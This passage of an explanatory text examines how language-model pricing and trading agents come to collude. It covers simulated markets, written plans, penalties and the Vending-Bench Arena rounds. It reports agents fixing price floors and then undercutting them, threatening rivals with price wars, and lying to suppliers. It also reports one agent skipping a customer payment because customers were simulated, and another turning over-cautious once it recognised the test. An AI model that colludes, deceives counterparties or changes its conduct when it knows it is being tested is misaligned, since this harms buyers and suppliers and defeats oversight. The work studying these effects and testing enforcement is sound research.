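GPT-5.2's average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but its index was only 0.43. The index would have been 0.89 if both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, periods or runs. An average price can therefore overstate how well sellers cooperate.

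Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about patience, because the prompt still included an instruction to maximise profit over many periods and didn't specify how much to discount later profits.

The language models needed far less time than Q-learning. For a seller that changes its price daily, 300 periods is about ten months. But the models had already been trained on a great deal of writing about prices and competition, so they weren't learning the market from nothing.

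The effect varies between models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. The profit prompt again produced higher prices, and the average price was above the competitive level in 76% of runs. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% of runs were above that level, and the average price was below it. DeepSeek's two sellers tended to move their prices together, although many pairs stayed close to the competitive price.

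Wording also mattered in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, $v$, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid, and a coin toss settled ties. If the auction were held only once, both would bid $v$ in equilibrium and earn nothing. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned an average of $0.115v$ each, at the seller's expense. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned $0.006v$. Two bidders that both bid almost nothing would earn about $0.5v$ each, so the first group earned about a quarter of what full cooperation would have earned them.

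### Plans as evidence of motive

Researchers can study why the agents kept prices high by analyzing their written plans. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the plans GPT-4 wrote in two-seller markets. Only 239, about one in 370, mentioned a price war. They compared these with example sentences about avoiding or starting a price war, using a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and 221 were closer to the examples about avoiding one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote 60% of those 221.

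To test whether such plans affect prices, the researchers rewound the markets to an early period and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its insights in case these contradicted the new plan. The agent then set a substantially higher price than in the original run. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the average price fell by 0.038, about 8% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Since they erased the insights in both experiments and prices moved in opposite directions, the erasure alone can't explain the results.

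The experiments show that a plan about price wars can raise prices, but not that fear of a price war was the main reason for the high prices in the original runs, where plans rarely mentioned one. The agents told to prefer earlier profits provide some evidence against that explanation. Their plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as those of agents with the ordinary undercutting prompt, yet the two groups charged almost the same prices.

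Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the prices. After accounting for an agent's own previous price, they found that agents given the profit prompt charged about 10 cents less when their rival's previous price had been a dollar lower. With the undercutting prompt, the difference was only about 2 cents. The researchers describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But prices are strategic complements in this market, so a seller with no intention of punishing its rival would also respond to a lower price by cutting its own. A seller that best-responded to its rival's last price would change its own by about 40 cents for each dollar. The regression therefore can't distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition in which sellers adjust their prices slowly. A deviation test would be more informative because it would show whether a price cut costs the agent money.

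An agent's description of its own intentions is weaker evidence than its plans. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, the answer was no. A shop owner could believe that answer and still end up with a pricing agent that keeps prices high together with a rival's agent. Written plans are most useful when researchers can change them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

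### Trading agents in financial markets

Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where, as Calvano and colleagues note, agents could interact millions of times within days or even hours. Traders also cooperate differently from shops, usually by trading less.

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth \$12 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by \$1. If they buy $q_A$ and $q_B$ shares at the resulting price, A earns $q_A(12 - q_A - q_B)$. This is the same formula as in the quantity game between the kettle shops, so each trader again earns \$16 if they compete and buy 4 shares each, or \$18 if both hold back and buy 3. When both hold back, sellers receive \$2 less per share, and the price ends up further from the share's true value, so it gives other investors less information.

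In *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Rogelberg (2025) reports on experiments by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and a colleague that found this kind of restraint. Their trading agents learned by trial and error in simulated markets and earned more than they would have under competition. The agents could not communicate and were not programmed to collude. The researchers identified two mechanisms that closely match the two sides of the dispute over Q-learning sellers.

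In one, the agents traded cautiously until a large price swing set off a period of aggressive trading, much as in Green and Porter's cartel. In the other, an agent that had lost money on an aggressive trade stopped making such trades, even where they would have been more profitable. Because all the agents developed the same bias, none took advantage of the others' caution. Dou told Rogelberg that the agents "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal".

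The researchers varied how much random trading, or noise, moved prices, which may affect the two mechanisms differently. Threats work best when there is little noise, because noise makes aggressive trading hard to tell from chance, the same problem the cartel faced. The learning bias doesn't require agents to detect what the others are doing, and noise can even strengthen it. Noise makes an aggressive trade more likely to lose money by bad luck, and an agent that then abandons such trades never learns that they are profitable on average. Making trades harder to observe could therefore weaken threats between AI traders without making the traders compete.

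Agents that plan ahead could profit more actively from other investors. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research involving Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, if a share is worth \$100, speculators might buy until it reaches \$103, wait for trend-followers to push it to \$110, and then sell to them. An agent that judged each trade only by its immediate profit would have no reason to pay \$103 for the share, but an agent that predicted the trend-followers' response would. The trend-followers would bear the loss when the price fell back.

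## What strengthens or breaks cooperation among sellers

In most experiments so far, every seller ran the same agent with the same instructions and the same data. Real competitors differ in ways such as how soon they want profit, whether they buy data on their rivals' prices, and which company's model their agents run on. Some of these differences should make it harder for sellers to keep prices high together, and researchers have begun to test them one at a time.

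### Patience

The patience threshold applies to each seller separately. If shop B cares only about this month's profit, it will undercut shop A however patient A is, so no threat can hold both shops at the high price. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). Each pairing ran ten times, and a run stopped once the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

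| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |

The pairs with equal patience behaved as the theory predicts, but the mixed pair's price did not fall all the way to 1.47, as it should have without a credible threat. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. Against a price of 1.65, the most profitable reply for a single period is 1.55, but charging 1.60 instead reduces profit by less than 1%. A patient seller that expected its rival to reply in this way would earn most at about 1.64, so the two agents priced much like the leader and follower in the differentiated kettle market. A patient seller can therefore gain by leading prices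 up even when its rival's impatience removes the threat of retaliation.

Keppo and colleagues also ran each of these pairings five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Unequal patience and unequal data again lowered prices. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, far above the monopoly price, while two impatient ones averaged 1.05, barely above cost. If both sellers charged 2.31 in every period, their collusion index would be only 0.14, because so many customers would buy nothing.

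### What each seller can see

Unequal data changes the patience threshold. Suppose a shop's rival detects a price cut with probability $\rho$ and then prices low forever. In the notation used earlier for the grim trigger, the shop is willing to keep its price high if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{(\pi_D - \pi_C) + \rho\,(\pi_C - \pi_P)}.$$

For the kettle shops, the patience threshold is $1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the rival notices. The threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time, and 1 if it never notices, in which case no amount of patience is enough.

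In the experiment, one patient agent saw both sellers' past prices, while the other saw only its own prices, sales and profit. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run described in detail, the agent with less data chose 1.60 at the start and stayed there. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55 to win more customers. Cooperation failed in this run because a price rise went unnoticed, which differs slightly from the model, where it breaks down because a price cut can go unnoticed.

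Keppo and colleagues connect this result to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public data in pricing algorithms. The experiment imposed a much stronger restriction by hiding the rival's prices altogether. Where sellers post their prices online, a rule about non-public data would leave most of that price information available.

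Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed the information that both sellers received. In their main market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Competition should push the price to cost or just above it. Most agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers compared two ways of deploying it:

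- A full-history agent sets one price every period after reading up to 100 periods of data, including its rival's prices. This is essentially Fish and colleagues' design.
- A summary agent sees only how much each of its own prices has sold and earned. Every 25 or 50 periods it assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and the software draws prices from that distribution until the next update. This needs far fewer calls to the model, so it is cheaper to run.

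When both sellers used full-history agents, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When both used summary agents, prices fell to the competitive range and buyers kept 95%.

The two designs differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time, using the market with slightly different products. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the full-history agent produced a probability distribution instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw history with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Doing both lowered it further, and with the complete summary design, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The effect sizes are uncertain because each version had just five runs, and results varied widely between runs for the information changes.

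A likely reason is that a summary by price omits the order of events. The agent can see that a price of 0.30 sold badly, but not that its rival followed it up to 0.30 or answered a cut with another cut. It can learn only from its own rewards, much like a naive learner. The agents' written notes fit this account: at least 96% discussed the opponent when agents had raw histories and visible prices, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and hidden prices.

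### The number of sellers

The patience threshold for sustaining the monopoly price rises with the number of sellers. It is 0.39 for two sellers, 0.56 for four and 0.62 for five. All three are well below 0.95, so agents that patient could sustain the monopoly price in each of these markets, and the experiment tests whether they reach it.

Keppo and colleagues report prices 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measure all four against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table instead compares each result with the competitive price for the same number of sellers. These benchmarks follow from the demand formula, and the index assumes that every seller always charges the observed price.

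| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Above own competitive price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers charged more than two partly because of how the demand formula treats variety. Each new seller adds a slightly different product, so fewer buyers go without at any given price, and a monopolist controlling all the products would charge more. But the monopoly price rises by only about 0.07 between two and three sellers, while the observed price rose by 0.20. The three-seller markets ended very close to 2.00, which is both the monopoly price and a round number, and this may have made it easy for the sellers to settle there without communicating. One agent justified charging 2.00 by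 saying that it matched its competitors.

Four sellers took an average of 542 periods to bring their prices together, compared with 208 for three. Five sellers never did so within 1,000 periods, and they began to cite the fear of being undercut in their explanations. The price of 1.51 is the lowest of the five in the final period, so it probably understates what buyers typically paid. Five sellers came much closer to competitive pricing than two did, but "3% above competitive" exaggerates how close.

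For some agents, the number of sellers doesn't determine whether they cooperate. In Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods, three full-history agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices, which averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods. Four such agents reached the maximum price of 0.36 by period 74 and stayed there. Each result comes from a single run, so together they show that four sellers can cooperate, but not that four cooperate better than three.

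### Sellers that run on different models

Cooperation survived when Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. Two large models reached an average price of 1.80, and the mixed pair reached 1.78, though it took more than twice as long. The patience threshold doesn't depend on model size, and these agents had the same discount factor and the same data.

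In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady, averaging 1.82, while the smaller one experimented and then settled between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then cut its price to 1.75. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the larger model's seller earns 0.343 per potential buyer and the smaller model's seller earns 0.300, which is still more than the 0.223 it would earn under competition. In that run, the difference in model size affected how the sellers divided the profit more than how much buyers paid.

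A Q-learning rival had a much larger effect. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning sellers against each other, then matched them with language models. Prices never settled. The language model tried to hold its price steady to invite cooperation, but the Q-learning seller kept changing its price, and the language model eventually cut its own. The lowest price in the last period averaged 1.51 if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of two kinds of algorithm. But Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers also stopped cooperating when they met unfamiliar Q-learning sellers, so the cause may be that the sellers hadn't trained together.

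Lee tested combinations of models more systematically, in markets with four sellers. The sellers used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee set reasoning to the lowest level available and ran each of the 11 market compositions 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. In those periods, the competitive price would be 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

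| Models running the four sellers | Price | Collusion index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
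| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The index for the GPT markets is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but these sellers weren't competing. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to around 3.00. If all four sellers charge 3.00, only 7% of potential buyers make a purchase, and each seller earns 0.034, less than half what it would earn under competition. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its price. Buyers did slightly worse than they would have under a monopoly. Four of the Gemini markets had the same problem. Their prices stayed at Gemini's opening price of 3.00, and the agents described the result as stable cooperation.

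Mixing models did not reliably reduce cooperation among the sellers. The mixed markets averaged an index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Among the two-model markets, those with Gemini cooperated most. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 periods and then barely changed them, so markets that started at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. None of the differences for particular pairs of models is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

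### Leading the price and undercutting it

Gemini raised prices the most but profited the least of the three models that cooperated. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini's sellers charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller earns 0.197 and a Gemini seller 0.167. In this pattern, which economists call price leadership, one firm sets a high price and the others sell more by charging slightly less.

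In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When all four models competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini was still third. A regulator that penalised the price leader would often be penalising the seller that had gained the least from the high price.

The leader could have closed the gap by matching or undercutting its rival's price. But after period 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. A seller following a grim trigger strategy would have cut its price after the first undercut and kept it low. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because sellers had mostly stopped reacting, and a rival that undercut them more aggressively might have taken much more of the profit.

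Bichler and colleagues found a related pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one agent holds or keeps restoring a high price and another gains sales by charging less. They paired a full-history agent with an agent that worked from summaries but could see its rival's prices. After about 45 periods, both moved to the top of the price range. In the last 100 periods, the full-history agent always charged the maximum of 0.36. The other matched it in two-thirds of those periods and charged 0.347, one step less, in the rest.

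With 1,000 units sold per period, the agents earn 130 each when they match prices. When one undercuts by a step, it earns 247 and the other earns nothing. The undercutter therefore averaged 169 per period and the agent that held the high price averaged 87. Even at the top of the competitive range, each would have earned only 13, so the agent that lost sales still did far better than it would have in a price war. A player facing extortion also gets the smaller share but still prefers it to joint defection.

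Hiding the full-history agent's prices from its rival changed this pattern. The rival could no longer aim one step below the maximum, but it could tell from its own sales that high prices were working, so it raised its price. The full-history agent then sometimes undercut the rival to win back customers before returning to a high price. These cycles lowered the average market price from about 0.36 to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. The rival earned 71% of the profit despite having less information.

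The agent with more information doesn't always earn more, either. In one set of pairings, with all prices visible, a full-history agent played one that set single prices from summaries. The summary agent took 86% of the late profit on Gemini 3 Flash, while the full-history agent took 96% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning on. Each of these mixed pairings ran only once.

The same full-history agent could also get a much simpler rival to raise its prices. Bichler and colleagues paired it with a program that raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after none. From period 3 on, the agent charged the same price as the program, so they split the sales. The program therefore kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum by period 21. This approach worked less well against stronger learners that used the agent's price to work out what every other price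 would have earned them. One such learner stayed a step or two below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit.

These results help explain why the studies seem to disagree about differences between sellers. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such differences make cooperation fragile, whereas Lee finds no overall effect from mixing models, and Bichler and colleagues find high prices in several mixed pairings. The outcome seems to depend on how a seller responds when a rival raises its price. The 14-billion-parameter model and Lee's DeepSeek sellers stayed close to the higher price, so cooperation survived. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own unchanged, and the Q-learning seller changed its price unpredictably, so the seller that raised its price gained little in either case. A difference between two firms' software is therefore a poor predictor of cooperation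 unless one knows whether it changes how they respond to a price increase.

Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model with 100 periods of history, while Lee's agents had minimal reasoning and saw only 20 periods. The studies also used different measures, and a market can score high on price but low on profit, as the one with Lee's GPT sellers did.

### Prohibitions and penalties

A firm or regulator could simply tell pricing agents not to collude. If the agents only pursue profit, an instruction leaves their incentives unchanged. An enforced penalty changes them if

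$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance that cooperation among the sellers leads to a penalty, $S$ is the size of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from cooperating. Each kettle shop earns 2 more a month when both price high than when both price low. If a regulator catches them in one month out of ten, the fine must be at least 20.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a quantity market with two products and two firms, each able to make one product more cheaply than its rival. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per rule. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the products between them, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

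| Rule | Average score | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 6% |

Under the last rule, a program monitored the firms' output. It could issue a warning, fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or exclude it from the market for several rounds. It intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the threat alone usually didn't deter the firms. Mixed pairs divided the market about as much as same-model pairs, which agrees with Lee's overall result.

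The score is a weak guide to what buyers paid. In equilibrium, the firm with lower costs sells about 47 units of a product and its rival about 27, at a price of 63. In earlier experiments with this market, firms often settled on about 80 and 5. The price is then only 57.50 because total output is higher, even though the split looks like severe market division. The monitoring program also used the same kinds of statistics as the score, so agents that learned to avoid fines would improve their score whatever happened to prices. Total profit fell by 16% under enforcement, but the fines may account for some of that drop.

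Experiments in price markets show the effect on buyers more clearly. Garra tested several rules on the DeepSeek sellers with the profit prompt, seven times each. Without any rule, the average price was 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. A penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge reduced it to 8%, even though the agents weren't told about it and saw only lower profits. To calculate such a penalty, a regulator has to know the competitive price, which requires good estimates of costs and demand.

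Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices near the old competitive level. The two language-model sellers' average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.39. This was the strongest effect, but it combines ordinary competition from a new seller with any disruption to cooperation from the random prices.

Instructing agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, had a far larger effect in Keppo and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini. The agents then priced between 1.03 and 1.05 in three of the four pairings. Two patient agents had averaged a price of 2.31 without the instruction, and at the lower prices they would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit. Few firms would choose such a prompt, and Keppo and colleagues note that regulators would struggle to check whether a firm was using it.

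Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues got the opposite result with what appears to be the same model. Their prohibition raised the score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. One possible reason is that an agent told not to collude in a price market can just cut its price, while in the two-product market, concentrating on the product it makes more cheaply may look like ordinary good business. If so, whether a written rule works depends on the model and on how easily the agent can turn the rule into a different action.

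Instructions can also make cooperation between sellers steadier even when nobody intends it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two sellers shared a set of strategic instructions, which another language model rewrote after studying the results of several simulated markets. That model could not use the instructions to pass secret information. The new instructions included keeping a stable price gap and avoiding ties. After three rounds of rewriting, prices were more stable and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a joint monopoly. The effect carried over to markets with different demand.

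Total profit didn't rise significantly, so the rewriting seems to have made the sellers' cooperation more orderly but not more profitable. Both sellers received the same instructions, and the rewriting model saw both sellers' records, so the set-up is more like a vendor improving its product for all its customers than a firm improving its own agent. A firm acting alone might end up with instructions for undercutting its rival. But a shared vendor could produce coordination that no seller asked for, just through ordinary product improvement.

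### Evidence from real markets

The most direct field evidence on adoption concerns older pricing software. Lee recounts a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one had. If the software raised margins only by estimating demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too. Brown and MacKay's model of fast and slow sellers can't fully explain the pattern either, because in that model one fast seller is enough to raise prices.

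The German result fits the idea that each seller's software must respond to the other's prices, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The stations' software might have learned to retaliate, or it might have failed to discover profitable price cuts, as in the dispute over Q-learning. Stations also chose when to adopt the software, so other changes in their local markets could have contributed to the higher margins.

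Researchers know much less about language models that set real prices. Besides Delta, Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares price changes for a person to approve. None of these examples shows how two competing language-model sellers behave. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that such systems were too new to have produced large-scale public data, and the later studies by Lee and by Bichler and colleagues also relied on simulated markets.

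Even once such data exist, average prices alone would not show how the sellers behaved. An average of 0.26 in Bichler and colleagues' market could come from two sellers holding a steady price or from one repeatedly undercutting the other. Investigators would also need each seller's prices over time and a record of when each firm adopted its agent and what data the agent could access, all of which firms have little reason to publish.

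## Agents that bargain and make promises

Most of the sellers described so far could signal to each other only through their prices. Language models can also write to each other, so one kettle shop's agent could email the other shop's and offer to keep its price high. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it is free to send and binds neither shop. Whether the other shop should believe the message depends on what the sender gains from being believed.

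### When a costless message carries information

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which one player knows a fact and can send any message about it to another player, who has to act on it. Suppose a wholesaler knows how many kettles shop A could sell next month, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A wants to order exactly the number it could sell, and the wholesaler wants it to order 10 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wanted.

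The wholesaler can't credibly report the exact number. If A believed the report, the wholesaler would add 10. A would learn to subtract 10, and the wholesaler would then add 20. But a vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the wholesaler says only that demand is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". A orders the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If demand is exactly 30, the wholesaler wants an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers an order of 15 when demand is below 30 and an order of 65 when demand is above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

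If the wholesaler wants A to over-order by a fraction $b$ of the whole range, its messages can distinguish at most $N$ grades of demand, where $N$ is the largest whole number for which

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

A gap of 1 kettle allows seven grades and a gap of 10 allows two. A gap of 25 or more allows only one, so A learns nothing. Even when A and the wholesaler have close interests, there is another equilibrium in which A ignores every message and the wholesaler has no reason to make them informative.

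The same reasoning applies to promises, which concern the sender's own future behaviour. If the kettle shops meet only once, A wants B to price high whatever A plans to do. B's high price raises A's profit from 0 to 3 if A prices high and from 1 to 5 if A prices low. A would therefore send the same promise either way, so B learns nothing from it. But when the two drivers are trying to clear a path for an ambulance, each wants the other to know which way it will really move, so a message saying "left" is believable.

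When sellers meet repeatedly, a message can help them settle on one of the many prices that the folk theorem allows, but they still need a reason to keep to that price.

### A price floor of \$2.15

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, gives a language-model agent \$500 and has it run a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

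In the July 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed. According to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one exchange. All three were buying drinks at \$1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below \$2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to \$2.14.

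Some illustrative numbers show why the promise was weak. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At \$2.15, each seller sells 30 bottles and earns \$19.50. A seller that charges \$2.14 alone sells all 90 and earns \$57.60, a gain of \$38.10. If the others match \$2.14 the next day, each seller earns \$19.20, so the undercutter loses only 30 cents a day and takes 127 days to lose its first-day gain. If the others instead cut their prices to cost, the undercutter loses \$19.50 a day and its gain is gone after two days. The agents also knew that the game ended after a year, so near the end they had little future profit to lose.

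Sol's undercut is the best-known example, but Opus 5 broke the most agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT and one for Kimi. These totals don't account for how many agreements each model made, and Opus 5 may have had more to break because it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It once noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products.

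Reports of this round often give the wrong balance for Opus 5. TechRepublic and Vending Times (2026) both present \$11,182 as its result against the other models, but Andon Labs lists that figure as a score for an agent running a vending machine alone. The table also includes the September round, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Round | Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
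|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | \$9,619 | About \$7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | About \$7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | About \$3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | \$10,530 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | \$8,094 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | \$7,930 |

Opus 5 did better than Sol when each ran alone but slightly worse when they competed. The three September sellers earned about \$26,600 between them, compared with about \$17,600 in July, although none colluded. Balances also depend on how cheaply an agent buys and how well it stocks its machine, so a high balance is poor evidence of a cartel.

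### How conduct differs between models

The Arena rounds of 2026 produced quite different behaviour:

| Round | Models | Games | Price agreements among the sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in every game |
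| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Newer models were not consistently better or worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) later found that Fable 5 had partly returned to the earlier models' behavior. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten with so few runs. By September, Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

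The models are hard to compare because their opponents changed in every round. A model that accepts invitations to collude but never sends them will look honest if nobody invites it. A model that refused to collude with rivals could still be dishonest with others. All three September models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

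Some agents tried to enforce promises with threats. After one agreement, Opus 4.8 raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. In other cases, after rivals cut their prices, it warned them that it could outlast them in a price war. Such a threat isn't binding either, but it is easier to believe than a promise to keep prices high, because once an agreement has failed, each seller's best response is to compete.

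### Profit instructions, simulation and missing enforcement

One objection to these results is that the agents were following their instructions. Under the solo test's prompt, only the agent's final bank balance counts. A real firm would presumably also instruct its agent to obey the law. But instructions alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 refused every invitation in June while Fable 5 kept sending them.

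An agent that wants to come first has more reason to break an agreement than one that wants to earn as much as possible. TechRepublic describes the agents' task in July as making more money than the other models. If the two kettle shops cared only about their lead over each other, the payoffs would be 0 each whenever their prices matched, and 5 and −5 when one undercut the other. That is a zero-sum game, so neither shop would have any reason to cooperate. With three sellers, two can still gain by working together against the third.

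The agents also often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. Andon Labs accepts that this awareness helps models excuse their conduct, but doubts that it explains everything. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused when the testers tried to make it commit insurance fraud, though those victims would also have been simulated. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

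This reply is only partly convincing, because a model might treat price agreements as legitimate in a business game and still treat fraud as unacceptable. Opus 4.8 reasoned along these lines when it noted that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message.

Knowing about the test can also make an agent too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a solo test in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, including its model of demand. When a supplier went out of business, Claude treated this as a possible trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th. It could therefore behave better or worse with a real shop than in the test.

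The July round's most important limitation is its lack of enforcement. The agents could report misconduct to a management address, but every email got the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Nobody intervened, so the expected penalty for collusion was zero.

The reasons agents give for refusing to collude suggest which of them would behave differently if enforcement changed. Opus 4.8 once declined to raise prices with a rival because this was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that refuses for this reason may start colluding once it learns that nobody punishes it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. If that is an agent's real reason for refusing, a lack of punishment gives it no reason to start.

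### Messages between sellers in an auction

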